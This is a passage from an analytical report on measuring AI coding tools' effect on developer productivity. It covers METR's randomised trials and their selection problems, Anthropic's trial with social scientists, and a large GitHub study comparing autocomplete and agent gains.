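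Apart from over-optimism, the best-supported cause is that the developers knew their code well. During the second half of the study, before the coin toss for each task, they rated how often they had done similar work and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks and on those needing little documentation. The paper calls this moderate evidence. One participant wrote of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes), estimated that AI had saved three hours. Goedecke, an engineer at GitHub, finds familiarity the most convincing of the paper's explanations, partly from experience of fixing familiar bugs faster than Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4 could.

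This explanation also fits the earlier timed trials, in which AI saved, or probably saved, time for freelancers and Google engineers working on code that was new to them. But the trials also differed in their tools, tasks and participants, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results is due to familiarity.

The evidence about project size comes almost entirely from what developers said. One reported that AI had made odd changes elsewhere in the code during a large restructuring and "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Others complained that the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which lines had to stay so that older data would still work. Becker and colleagues argue that large, old projects contain more of this knowledge than small ones. This is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because it had no comparison group working on small projects.

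The trial has better data on the quality of the AI's output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the code by hand.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a follow-up in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 of the trial's tasks, from two of the projects, with no human help. Its code passed the project's own tests 38% of the time. But METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could have merged unchanged. All 15 had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, poor documentation or formatting errors. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on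 average to make the code ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

Those repair times alone don't explain a slowdown. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) on these tasks, so starting from the agent's draft would seem to save time. But the repair estimates are rough, and the people making them could compare the draft with the finished human solution. Developers in the trial had to work out what was wrong without that help, after spending time on prompts and sometimes on several failed attempts. Whether AI saves time depends on the total time these steps take, and the recordings give some idea of how long each took.

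METR paid people with programming experience to label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. After the researchers removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported times, 74 tasks remained for comparison. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to prompt the tools, wait for them and check their output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

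Becker and colleagues count the checking as evidence for the unreliable-output explanation, but they are unsure about the waiting. One developer said that larger edits took the AI a couple of minutes, and another described spending such waits on Twitter. However, one reported never waiting more than about 20 seconds. The percentages may be unrepresentative, because the labellers started with the shortest recordings. Newman learned from the researchers that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns were missing from this analysis.

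### Objections and replies

METR's trial had only sixteen developers, but it randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill don't distort the comparison. The small sample matters more when applying the result to other developers. The main confidence interval treats the sixteen as fixed. When the researchers allowed for the chance that they might have recruited a different group, by repeatedly resampling developers and then tasks from their data, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval already extended down to a 2% slowdown, so the case for a slowdown among experienced open-source developers in general is weaker than the headline result suggests. Twelve of the sixteen appeared to slow down, but the individual figures are very noisy, as one developer completed 28 tasks and another only two.

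A more serious objection is that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Nearly all had used chat assistants such as ChatGPT, many for hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. If the editor takes weeks to learn, part of the slowdown METR measured came from developers still learning it.

The researchers found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before and those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. After watching the recordings, METR's staff judged that participants used Cursor about as well as the staff did. They also sent tips to anyone who was missing something obvious, such as telling the agent which files to look at.

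In the published analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the tools help after enough practice. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected a survey answer and told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both developers in the experienced group, its estimated speedup is about zero, but two people are too few to show whether practice helps. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may become worse at working without AI, which would make the tools look better in a comparison like this.

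The replies make it unlikely that a few more days of practice would have removed the slowdown. They don't show how developers with several hundred hours of practice would have done, as METR acknowledges. Participants' inexperience with Cursor also doesn't explain why the expert forecasters were wrong. METR had told them that only 25% of participants had used Cursor, an early figure that was too low, and they still predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

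Goedecke points out that nearly all the named projects are libraries or compilers, which need more careful code than, say, a start-up's prototype dashboard because other programmers depend on them. Becker and colleagues accept that the projects are unusual and consider their size and age part of the reason for the slowdown. They describe the results as consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tasks were also shorter than the developers' usual ones, because developers were asked to split up anything longer than two hours, and left out work such as design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this affects the result, since short, clear tasks suit AI but also suit someone who knows the project well.

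The participants may also have been unusual, because developers who depended heavily on AI might not have wanted to give it up for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study for that reason. The same reluctance undermined METR's repeat trial later in the year.

Another objection is that developers did more work on each task with AI. METR fixed the tasks in advance, but a request to "improve error messages" can mean ten minutes of work or a day. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. If those lines were useful tests and features, the developers may have got more done in the extra time.

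Newman, who co-founded Google Docs, raised this with the researchers, who replied that the 47% was weak evidence. Line counts vary enormously from task to task, partly because programs generate some files automatically, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They had also checked so many measures that one was likely to look interesting by chance. When they read through the changes, they saw only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. Newman, who gave feedback on a draft of the study and is sympathetic to it, still thinks that part of the extra time may have gone into more thorough work. His view seems fair, since the best evidence against it comes from developers' own reports,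 which this trial gives reasons to doubt.

The experiment may have changed how people worked. By Newman's count, developers who said they were "using AI as normal" completed 70 of the 246 tasks, while those experimenting with AI completed 119 and those using it as much as possible completed 57. The normal users also slowed down, though by less, and the paper treats the difference as inconclusive. People may also have tried harder on the tasks without AI, to beat the machine. Newman argues that such enthusiasm would have faded over the study, but the slowdown showed no sign of shrinking.

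Developers' use of AI on tasks that forbade it had little effect on the result. Labellers found three cases in 54 recordings of such tasks, and these would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, so unfinished work didn't favour either group. They also deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard, and told METR that their reasons were unrelated to whether AI was available.

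### What the result did not show

Becker and colleagues cautioned that their results do not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that the developers and projects they studied represent most software work. They studied nothing outside software. Even in their own sample, AI probably sped up some developers and some tasks.

The researchers thought that better use of the same models might have sped up these developers. Cursor normally had a model generate only a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tool could instead run many attempts at once and pick the best, or a company could train a model on one project's code. The researchers had not tested either approach.

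They also expected later models to do better. They thought more reliable output, shorter waits or better prompting could turn the slowdown into a speedup, even for experts on large projects. Although the solo agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed on tests, documentation and formatting, it had often written the core of a solution correctly, which they saw as "immense progress" over models from one or two years earlier. They wrote that if progress continued at that pace, developers in this setting might soon see a significant speedup.

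METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, describes the finding as a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in a specific relevant setting". In February 2026, after talking with participants in the repeat trial, METR thought AI tools were probably speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier, but its new data gave only very weak evidence of how much.

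## Why the repeat trial in late 2025 gave no reliable answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers, a wider range of projects and newer tools, to see how the effect of AI was changing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described the data as an unreliable signal, mainly because a growing number of developers would not join a study that made them do some of their work without AI.

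Ten of the sixteen original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 others. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each storing a project's code and its history. The new recruits' projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones. METR again allowed or forbade AI at random for each task, but it now paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

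The tools had also changed. During 2025, more open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's account doesn't list the models participants used, but the results probably mix several, because Anthropic alone replaced its Opus model twice between May and November 2025.

METR (2026) estimated the effect separately for returning and new developers:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
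|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| 10 of those developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The first two rows also can't be used to measure how much the same people improved, because six of the original sixteen are missing from the second. The ten who returned were willing to give up AI on about half their tasks for a third of the old pay, and the six who didn't return may have gained more or less from AI. The new recruits' result is a little surprising, since Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more on small, new projects. But the two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

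People soon shared the 18% figure without these qualifications. In April, the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warned that they were treating it as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed. METR's own progress report for that winter said the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models, but the same passage called METR's method "now unreliable". Both statements can be true if AI was probably helping by an unknown amount. But METR's confidence that AI was helping more than before came largely from talking with participants and reasoning about what the data left out.

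### Missing developers and missing tasks

Developers had objected to working without AI before the repeat trial. Microsoft ended its Copilot comparison in spring 2023 because the control group wanted the tool too, and a participant in METR's first trial said afterwards that they would probably not join another. By late 2025 this reluctance was common enough to distort the results. One of the original developers wanted to help when METR asked them to return, but added, "I really like using AI!" Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

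Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI than they had a few months earlier. The pay cut probably contributed too. Someone who would accept slower work for $150 an hour might refuse it for $50, even if their opinion of AI hadn't changed. Because METR cut the pay while the tools were improving, it can't measure how much each change mattered.

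Suppose one in four developers refuses to join the trial. Those who refuse would have saved 50% of their time with AI, and the others save 10%. The average saving among all developers would be 20%, but the trial would show 10%.

Participants also withheld some of their own tasks. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand, explaining that "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

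In another invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves no time on 60 of them and cuts the time by 60% on the other 40.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's work | 100 | 100 | 60 + 16 = 76 | 24% |
| After withholding half of the high-gain tasks | 80 | 80 | 60 + 8 = 68 | 15% |

The trial shows a 15% saving when the true figure is 24%. METR's regression, which uses the logarithms of task times, would also understate the saving, giving about 20% for the submitted tasks and 31% for the full list. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison on the 80 tasks that the developer submitted, but 8,000 such tasks would only give a more precise estimate of 15%.

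In both examples, the missing people and tasks are the ones AI helps most. METR assumes the same is true of its real data, so it calls its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. It adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error, but that these developers probably include the most active AI users, who may be the most interesting group.

The argument depends on developers being right about where AI helps. If they withheld tasks because they wrongly believed AI would do them quickly, leaving those tasks out would change the average very little. The first trial gives METR's assumption some support, because its developers could partly tell where AI would help. But they greatly overestimated how much it would help, so a developer's claim that AI turns twenty hours into two isn't good evidence of a tenfold gain.

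Some developers submitted a task but didn't finish it after METR forbade them to use AI on it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. In the first trial, developers left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI. Unequal numbers of unfinished tasks are more harmful than withheld tasks because they make the two groups differ after random assignment.

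Without AI, a developer might take an hour on each of nine tasks and six hours on a tenth. With AI, the nine still take an hour each, but the tenth takes three. The average time is 1.5 hours without AI and 1.2 with it, a saving of 20%. If the developer gives up on the six-hour task when AI is forbidden, the average without AI falls to one hour, and AI seems to make the work 20% slower. METR's adjustment for forecast times would correct much of this error if the developer had expected the tenth task to be long, but it can't correct for a task that was unexpectedly hard.

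### Work that a clock doesn't capture

Agents also made the hours themselves hard to count, because some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran.

Suppose a developer spends ten minutes describing a bug to an agent, answers email for 50 minutes while it works, and then spends 15 minutes checking its fix. Fixing the bug by hand would have taken her an hour. If she reports only the 25 minutes of her own attention, the task took 58% less time with AI. If she reports the 75 minutes from start to finish, it took 25% more. Counting only her attention seems fairer, since she got other work done, but it leaves out the time she loses switching between tasks. If she looked in on the agent several times, she may not know how many minutes to report. Reporting is even harder when she runs agents on two study tasks at once and has to divide the same hour between them.

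The error could go in either direction, so it weakens METR's claim that the estimates are a lower bound. But only some participants ran several agents at a time, and METR judged the problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

Developers also told METR that they attempted different types of tasks when they had agents, choosing work that suited AI. The tasks in the study may therefore differ from those they did outside it, and a measured time saving may not equal a gain in value. Others said that using AI changed the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The measured times understate AI's contribution if the version with AI had better tests, and overstate it if the code was worse.

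### What an outside analyst found in the data

METR published the data from both trials. In March 2026 an outside blogger, TFD (2026), reanalysed the later trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, using a regression like METR's. The average time saving across all developers was 6%.

TFD then used the developers' advance forecasts to test whether AI helped more on the tasks where they expected it to. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least 60 minutes, compared with 5% on the rest. This fits METR's assumption that developers can partly tell where AI is useful.

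TFD didn't calculate confidence intervals for these estimates, so chance may explain the difference between 12% and 5%. TFD first tried the raw difference between the two forecasts and got odd results. It then chose the 60-minute threshold, which tended to produce a larger contrast, because the aim was to see how large the selection effects might be. The threshold also picks out long tasks, since nobody expects to save an hour on a 40-minute job, so part of the contrast may come from task length.

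TFD also used a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, and estimated an average saving of 7% and a saving of 25% for the developer who gained most. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Models of this kind reduce the exaggeration by pulling each developer's estimate towards the average, but they may not remove it.

TFD also roughly allowed for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that their speedups were at the high end of those in the study. Averaging the observed and assumed effects gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large speedup, and warned that the result was neither a best guess nor a real correction for selection.

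If the trial had lost as many tasks as it kept, and AI saved 12% on each lost task, the overall saving would rise only from 6% to about 9%. Even these generous assumptions give a modest figure because they limit the missing tasks to gains like those in the data. The true saving could be far larger only if the missing work differed greatly from the submitted work. The developer who withheld tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it was describing a 90% saving, and a few people like that could raise the average a lot. The trial can't show how common they were, so its data can't distinguish a saving of 10% from one of 50%.

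### METR's replacement designs

METR listed six ways to continue the research and had published on four of them by the end of November 2026. Its *Notes*, an index of its shorter research reports up to 16 November, includes no new trial of developers working with and without AI.

| Design | Problem it would reduce | Published by METR since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Refusals and unfinished tasks | No results listed |
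| Random assignment of people instead of tasks | Withheld tasks | No results listed |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Withheld tasks | A pilot comparing two models |
| Observational data | Refusals, because nobody gives up AI | Studies of public discoveries and an assessment of Anthropic |
| Questionnaires | Refusals, for the same reason | A survey of technical workers |
| Automated tests of agents | The need for human participants | Regular updates |

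Shorter trials would address the refusals most directly. A developer who won't give up AI for months may agree to a few days without it if the pay is good. But a short trial would leave little time for large tasks, and METR would learn nothing about how gains change with practice. A fixed budget would also cover only a third as many hours at $150 an hour as at $50.

Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would make them more likely to refuse to take part, because some would have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise. Differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel out when each person works both ways, but researchers need many more people to average them out when each works only one way. Cui and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with thousands of developers and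 still got a confidence interval 40 points wide.

METR has made the most progress with fixed tasks. It originally listed a trial in which people would do a set task with or without AI, but the November pilot gave everyone AI and compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. This removed the no-AI condition, which developers had been refusing. Because METR set the task, participants also could not withhold the most promising work. METR limited participants by their active hours, which reduces the confusion over time spent waiting for an agent.

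METR can't convert the participants' 1.8x speed-up with Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 into a gain over unaided work. If Opus 4.6 had made them twice as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them about 1.4 times as fast. The pilot's results are consistent with either case. All participants also had the same task, which was to make a script run faster. That task has an obvious score, unlike most jobs in an old codebase.

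Observational data avoid the problem of refusal, but they make it harder to work out what would have happened without AI. METR gave the example that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the commits on GitHub, which shows how widely the tool had spread by early 2026 but does not show whether it saved developers time. METR has also studied transcripts of its own staff's sessions with agents and asked technical workers about the value they were creating, but both methods depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

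METR combined several of these sources for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying the company's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included models from other companies. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The figures also describe how fast models improve, and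 a company could double that pace without its developers finishing individual tasks twice as fast.

Automated tests need no participants, but agents are improving so quickly that the tests soon become too easy to measure their progress. METR wrote in its winter progress report that it had added longer tasks to one such test, and that recent models had already nearly reached the limit of what the expanded set could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Even a good test of an agent working alone leaves out the time a developer spends instructing the agent and checking and repairing its work. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests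 in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark.

### Recruiting people who did not yet use agents

Researchers can also avoid refusals by recruiting people who don't yet use coding agents and so have none to give up. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company did this with social scientists, who write code to clean and analyse data but are mostly not software developers. The trial began in March 2026. Anthropic randomly gave 400 of the recruits two months of access to Claude Code, then surveyed them and a control group over six months.

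The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social-science study, so the extra projects may still lead to papers, though some may be abandoned or may have been less promising to begin with. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lack of extra papers as prominently as the rise in projects, given that it sells the tool.

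Anthropic's trial offered AI to people who didn't rely on it, and its control group could carry on as before, using whatever AI they liked. They had little reason to refuse to take part or to hold back their best projects, unlike METR's participants, who were being asked to give up AI they relied on.

But this means that the control group was also using AI. In that group, 25% used it to clean data, against 34% of those who had received Claude Code. The figures were 35% and 42% for analysis, and 28% and 39% for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different methods. Offering Claude Code therefore changed how only about one in ten researchers did each of these tasks. The 14% is an estimate of the effect of giving people free access to an agent. It probably understates the effect on those who used the agent heavily, and it isn't an estimate of how much AI as a whole adds to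 research.

The trial also leaves out everyone who had already chosen to use agents. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists early in 2026 as a baseline for the study. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* that 39% of the economists were using coding agents more than once a week, but point out that the survey's participants had selected themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that researchers with typically male names used agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, within the same discipline and career stage. The people still eligible in March were therefore probably less likely to be economists or men than social scientists as a whole, and may have seen less use for agents in their own work.

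Anthropic separately followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt agents. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader rated their work higher in quality. But productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so this doesn't show that agents made them more productive. The trial's random assignment can't show it either, because it covers only researchers who hadn't adopted agents on their own.

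The keenest users are missing from both METR's and Anthropic's studies. This makes METR's estimates hard to use, because METR wanted to measure the effect on experienced developers in general and lost some of the people it needed. Anthropic set out to study non-adopters, so its random comparison is still valid for them, but the result can't be extended to people who adopted earlier.

Researchers may not be able to use this design for long. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October 2026, which leaves fewer people who could join such a trial. The pool is even smaller where developers adopted AI early. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot for years before command-line agents arrived, so an experiment there could recruit people new to agents but hardly anyone new to AI.

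## Whether measured gains grew with newer tools and models

Observational studies avoid the refusals that undermined METR's repeat trial, and they let researchers apply one method to several generations of tools, which is hard to do with trials. The largest study of this kind, which Demirer and colleagues released in May 2026, follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers made about 40% more commits with autocomplete, about 140% more with interactive agents added, and about 180% more with autonomous agents as well. Demirer and colleagues also found some evidence that developers gained more when a company improved the model inside a tool they already used. Researchers studying whole projects have found smaller gains, some of which faded within months.

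### How the study dates adoption and picks comparisons

Public code doesn't directly show which AI tools a developer uses, so Demirer and colleagues inferred this from other evidence. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. They also used Microsoft's records to identify users of Copilot's interactive agent in 2025. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, so they dated a developer's adoption from her first commit to such a file in a public project. Codex and GitHub's autonomous agent create recognisable pull requests, which the researchers traced to the people who requested them.

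These dates are approximate. Someone may use Claude Code for weeks before writing a CLAUDE.md file. Some of the gain then falls in the "before" period, which makes the estimate too low.

The researchers then paired each adopter with the developer from exactly one year earlier whose commit count over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. Using an earlier year reduces private AI use in the comparison group. It also avoids comparing adopters with developers who still hadn't adopted AI tools in 2025. The keenest developers had probably adopted them by then, and the rest may have been becoming less active, which would make the tools look better than they are. Because the gap is exactly one year, holidays and busy seasons fall in the same weeks for both groups.

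Some developers in the data make hundreds of commits a week and others make one, so the researchers divided each person's weekly commits by her average over the eleven weeks before adoption. Suppose a developer averaged 4 commits a week before adopting Claude Code and made 10 in week 25, or 2.5 times her earlier average. Her match averaged 5 and made 5.5 in the corresponding week a year earlier, or 1.1 times. The difference of 1.4 counts as a 140% gain. The study averages these differences over all pairs, after capping the most extreme 1% at each end.

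Output jumps when people first try a tool. In the first week, commits rose by 87% with autocomplete and 259% with interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues therefore base their main estimates on weeks 21 to 30, when much of the initial excitement should have passed.

### Gains by tool, and by how active developers were

In Microsoft's data, people who adopt an autonomous agent also increase their use of interactive agents about fivefold. To separate the two effects, Demirer and colleagues counted commits inside an autonomous agent's pull requests as the agent's work and attributed any change in the developer's other commits to interactive agents. The split isn't perfect because a developer who hands routine fixes to an autonomous agent may use the time she saves to write more code herself, and that extra code would count as an effect of interactive agents.

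| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (GitHub Copilot, 2022) | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Interactive agents, all | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Claude Code | +186% | +140% | +199% |
| GitHub Copilot's interactive agent | +107% | +51% | +43% |
| Codex users' own commits | +107% | +74% | +94% |
| Autonomous agents' commits, all | +85% | +44% | +34% |
| GitHub's autonomous agent | +53% | +37% | +42% |
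| Codex | +135% | +51% | +31% |

The headline figures are sums of the last column. Autocomplete's 36% plus 109% for interactive agents makes 145%, and autonomous agents bring the total to 179%. The researchers did not follow the same people through all three steps, since the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025. Many of the agent users had probably used autocomplete before, so their baseline output may already have included some of its gain. If so, the gains should be multiplied rather than added, and the total would be about 230%.

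Claude Code's gain is more than four times that of Copilot's interactive agent, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is a better tool. Demirer and colleagues suggest that people who work from a command line may be more skilled and might have gained more from any agent. Their method can't separate the effect of a tool from differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't.

The gains were much larger for less active developers. The next table divides each group into quarters by commits before adoption:

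| Tool | Least active quarter | Second | Third | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +85% | +26% | +21% | +21% |
| Interactive agents | +217% | +113% | +79% | +62% |
| Autonomous agents' commits | +105% | +35% | +17% | +7% |

Developers in the least active quarter made less than one commit a week, so one extra commit a week would more than double their output. Interactive agents had a larger effect than autocomplete in every quarter of developers, including the most active, where the two groups started from similar levels (about 21 and 24 commits a week). This is good evidence that the difference between tool generations doesn't come only from 2025 adopters being less active.

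For the busiest developers, though, the measured gain depends on the method. As a check, Demirer and colleagues divided the change in commits for each tenth of developers by that tenth's average. For interactive agents, this gave gains of 36%, 25% and 12% in the three most active tenths, well below the 62% for the most active quarter in the main analysis. The main analysis averages individual percentages, so developers with low starting points can raise the result a lot.

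Gains from the different generations of tools are also closer in absolute terms. Autocomplete adopters made about 3.5 extra commits a week and Claude Code adopters about 4.1. The percentages differ much more because the autocomplete group made more commits to begin with, averaging 18 a week against about 6 for the people who later adopted agents.

### Better models or more practice

Claude Code's effect fell from 186% in the first ten weeks to 140% in the next ten, then rose to 199%. Practice could explain the rise, if developers need several months to learn to work with an agent. Better models could also explain it, in which case everyone should gain when a new model comes out, however long they have used the tool. The averages in the table can't separate these explanations because developers started on different dates, so week 25 fell in October for some and December for others.

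Demirer and colleagues therefore looked only at early adopters of each tool, who all started within about three weeks of each other. Because each week since adoption fell at about the same time for everyone in such a group, the researchers could compare rises and falls in the effect with release dates. Among the early Claude Code users, the effect declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and then Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after the company released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025.

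The early autocomplete users, by contrast, started in mid-2022 and used the same model throughout the period in the chart, because Copilot's model did not change until February 2023. Their gain jumped at first and then showed no upward trend, even though they had months to practise.

The shape of the Claude Code curve is also easier to explain by better models than by practice. People usually learn fastest at the beginning, so it would be odd for practice to bring no further gain between the summer and November and then a sudden gain in the week of a model release. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models are the main reason the long-run effect of interactive agents grew.

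That is the most likely explanation, but the test has several weaknesses. Within a group that started together, practice and calendar time increase together, so only the timing of the jump favours one explanation over the other. Comparing groups that started at different times would be more convincing. If the model caused the jump, the June and September starters should both have sped up in late November. If practice caused it, the September group should have sped up about three months after the June group.

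The evidence for Opus 4.5 also covers only a few weeks. The paper describes the group as people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its February 2025 release, but also calls them mid-2025 adopters. Its chart runs from March to December and begins eleven weeks before adoption, which fits people who started around the release of Opus 4 in late May. Thirty weeks later is shortly before Christmas, so Opus 4.5 was available for only about the last month of that period. The paper doesn't estimate the size of the jump separately.

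Other things may have changed at the same time. Anthropic could have improved Claude Code or loosened its usage limits when it released the new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so developers who used several tools got other new models within the same few weeks. Developers also drop out of the data after their last recorded commit, which leaves the more persistent ones in the later weeks. This dropout would probably cause a gradual rise rather than a sudden one, and it should have affected the autocomplete group too.

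Practice could matter for agents even though it made no visible difference for autocomplete, because agents take more learning to use well. A developer using autocomplete mostly accepts or rejects suggestions. With an agent, she has to learn which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and how closely to check the results.

Data from the company behind Cursor suggest that the two explanations overlap. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, which Cursor carried out with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Average weekly messages to the AI per user rose by 44%. Developers first used the better models to do more of their usual work, and took on more complex tasks four to six weeks later. Over the whole period, complex requests grew by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Melas-Kyriazi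 suggests that developers needed time to discover what a better model could do and that companies needed time to reorganise their work.

On this account, a new model gives people something new to learn, so some of the gain comes immediately and some later. But the study measured tool use, which can rise without any increase in finished work. The 44% also covers all eight months, including the time before Opus 4.5, so the new models can't have caused all of it.

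### Checks on the causal claim

To see how much of the gain came from people adopting tools at busy times, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro and Docker, two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for teams, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. They detected Docker adoption much as they did Claude Code's, from the first commit to a particular kind of file.

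| Tool | First week | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | +137% | +14% (not significant) |
| Docker | +413% | +23% |
| Autocomplete | +87% | +36% |
| Interactive agents | +259% | +109% |

Both tools show a large burst that fades within about five weeks. Docker's lasting 23% gain may be partly real because Docker can make collaboration easier, so the researchers treat 23% as the upper limit on this kind of bias. Subtracting all of it from the effect of interactive agents would still leave a gain of about 86%.

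Another reason to think 23% is a generous allowance is that the researchers compared people who adopted Docker in 2025 with developers from 2024, as they did for agents. Docker's figure therefore includes any general rise in output between the two years, and part of that rise may come from AI tools that the Docker users had also adopted.

The same check is less reassuring for autocomplete, because subtracting 23% from its 36% leaves only 13%. The GitHub Pro result is also imprecise. It comes from fewer than 1,200 adopters, and its 95% interval runs from about −7% to +36%. The paper describes this as no long-run effect, but the data don't rule out a bias as large as the whole autocomplete gain.

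Randomized experiments provide a better test of the autocomplete figure. Cui and colleagues' company experiments found 26% more pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues consider their 36% consistent with that. But the 36% is for commits, and their event study's estimate for pull requests is only 11%. That is still within the experiments' interval of 6% to 46%, so the event study doesn't seem to exaggerate the effect of autocomplete on pull requests. No experiment of similar size has checked the much larger figures for agents.

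The study doesn't cover work in private code, which includes most commercial software. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers found that their method identifies only 24% of the people who use GitHub's autonomous agent. It captures 73% of those people's use of the agent, so its data on developers who work in public is fairly complete. It misses the other 76% of users, many of whom may be employees working on large private codebases with strict reviews.

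Adopters also chose to use the tools, and matching on past commits can't account for ambition, free time or the kind of project someone is about to start. The comparison with Docker partly addresses this, since people also add Docker when a project becomes serious. But someone who leaves a job to build a product with Claude Code may work more for many months, and the study would attribute all the extra work to the tool.

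Agents may also change what a commit contains. If an agent saves its work after every small step, a developer's commit count can double without her getting twice as much done. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall, but agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so a commit with as many lines as before may do less. Even with interactive agents, the same developers published only about 20% more releases.

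### Studies that found smaller or shorter gains

Sarkar also found that companies using Cursor's agent as their default merged 39% more pull requests than those that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Reverted changes did not rise significantly, and the share of bug fixes fell. More experienced developers were more likely to ask the agent to explain code or plan work before writing any.

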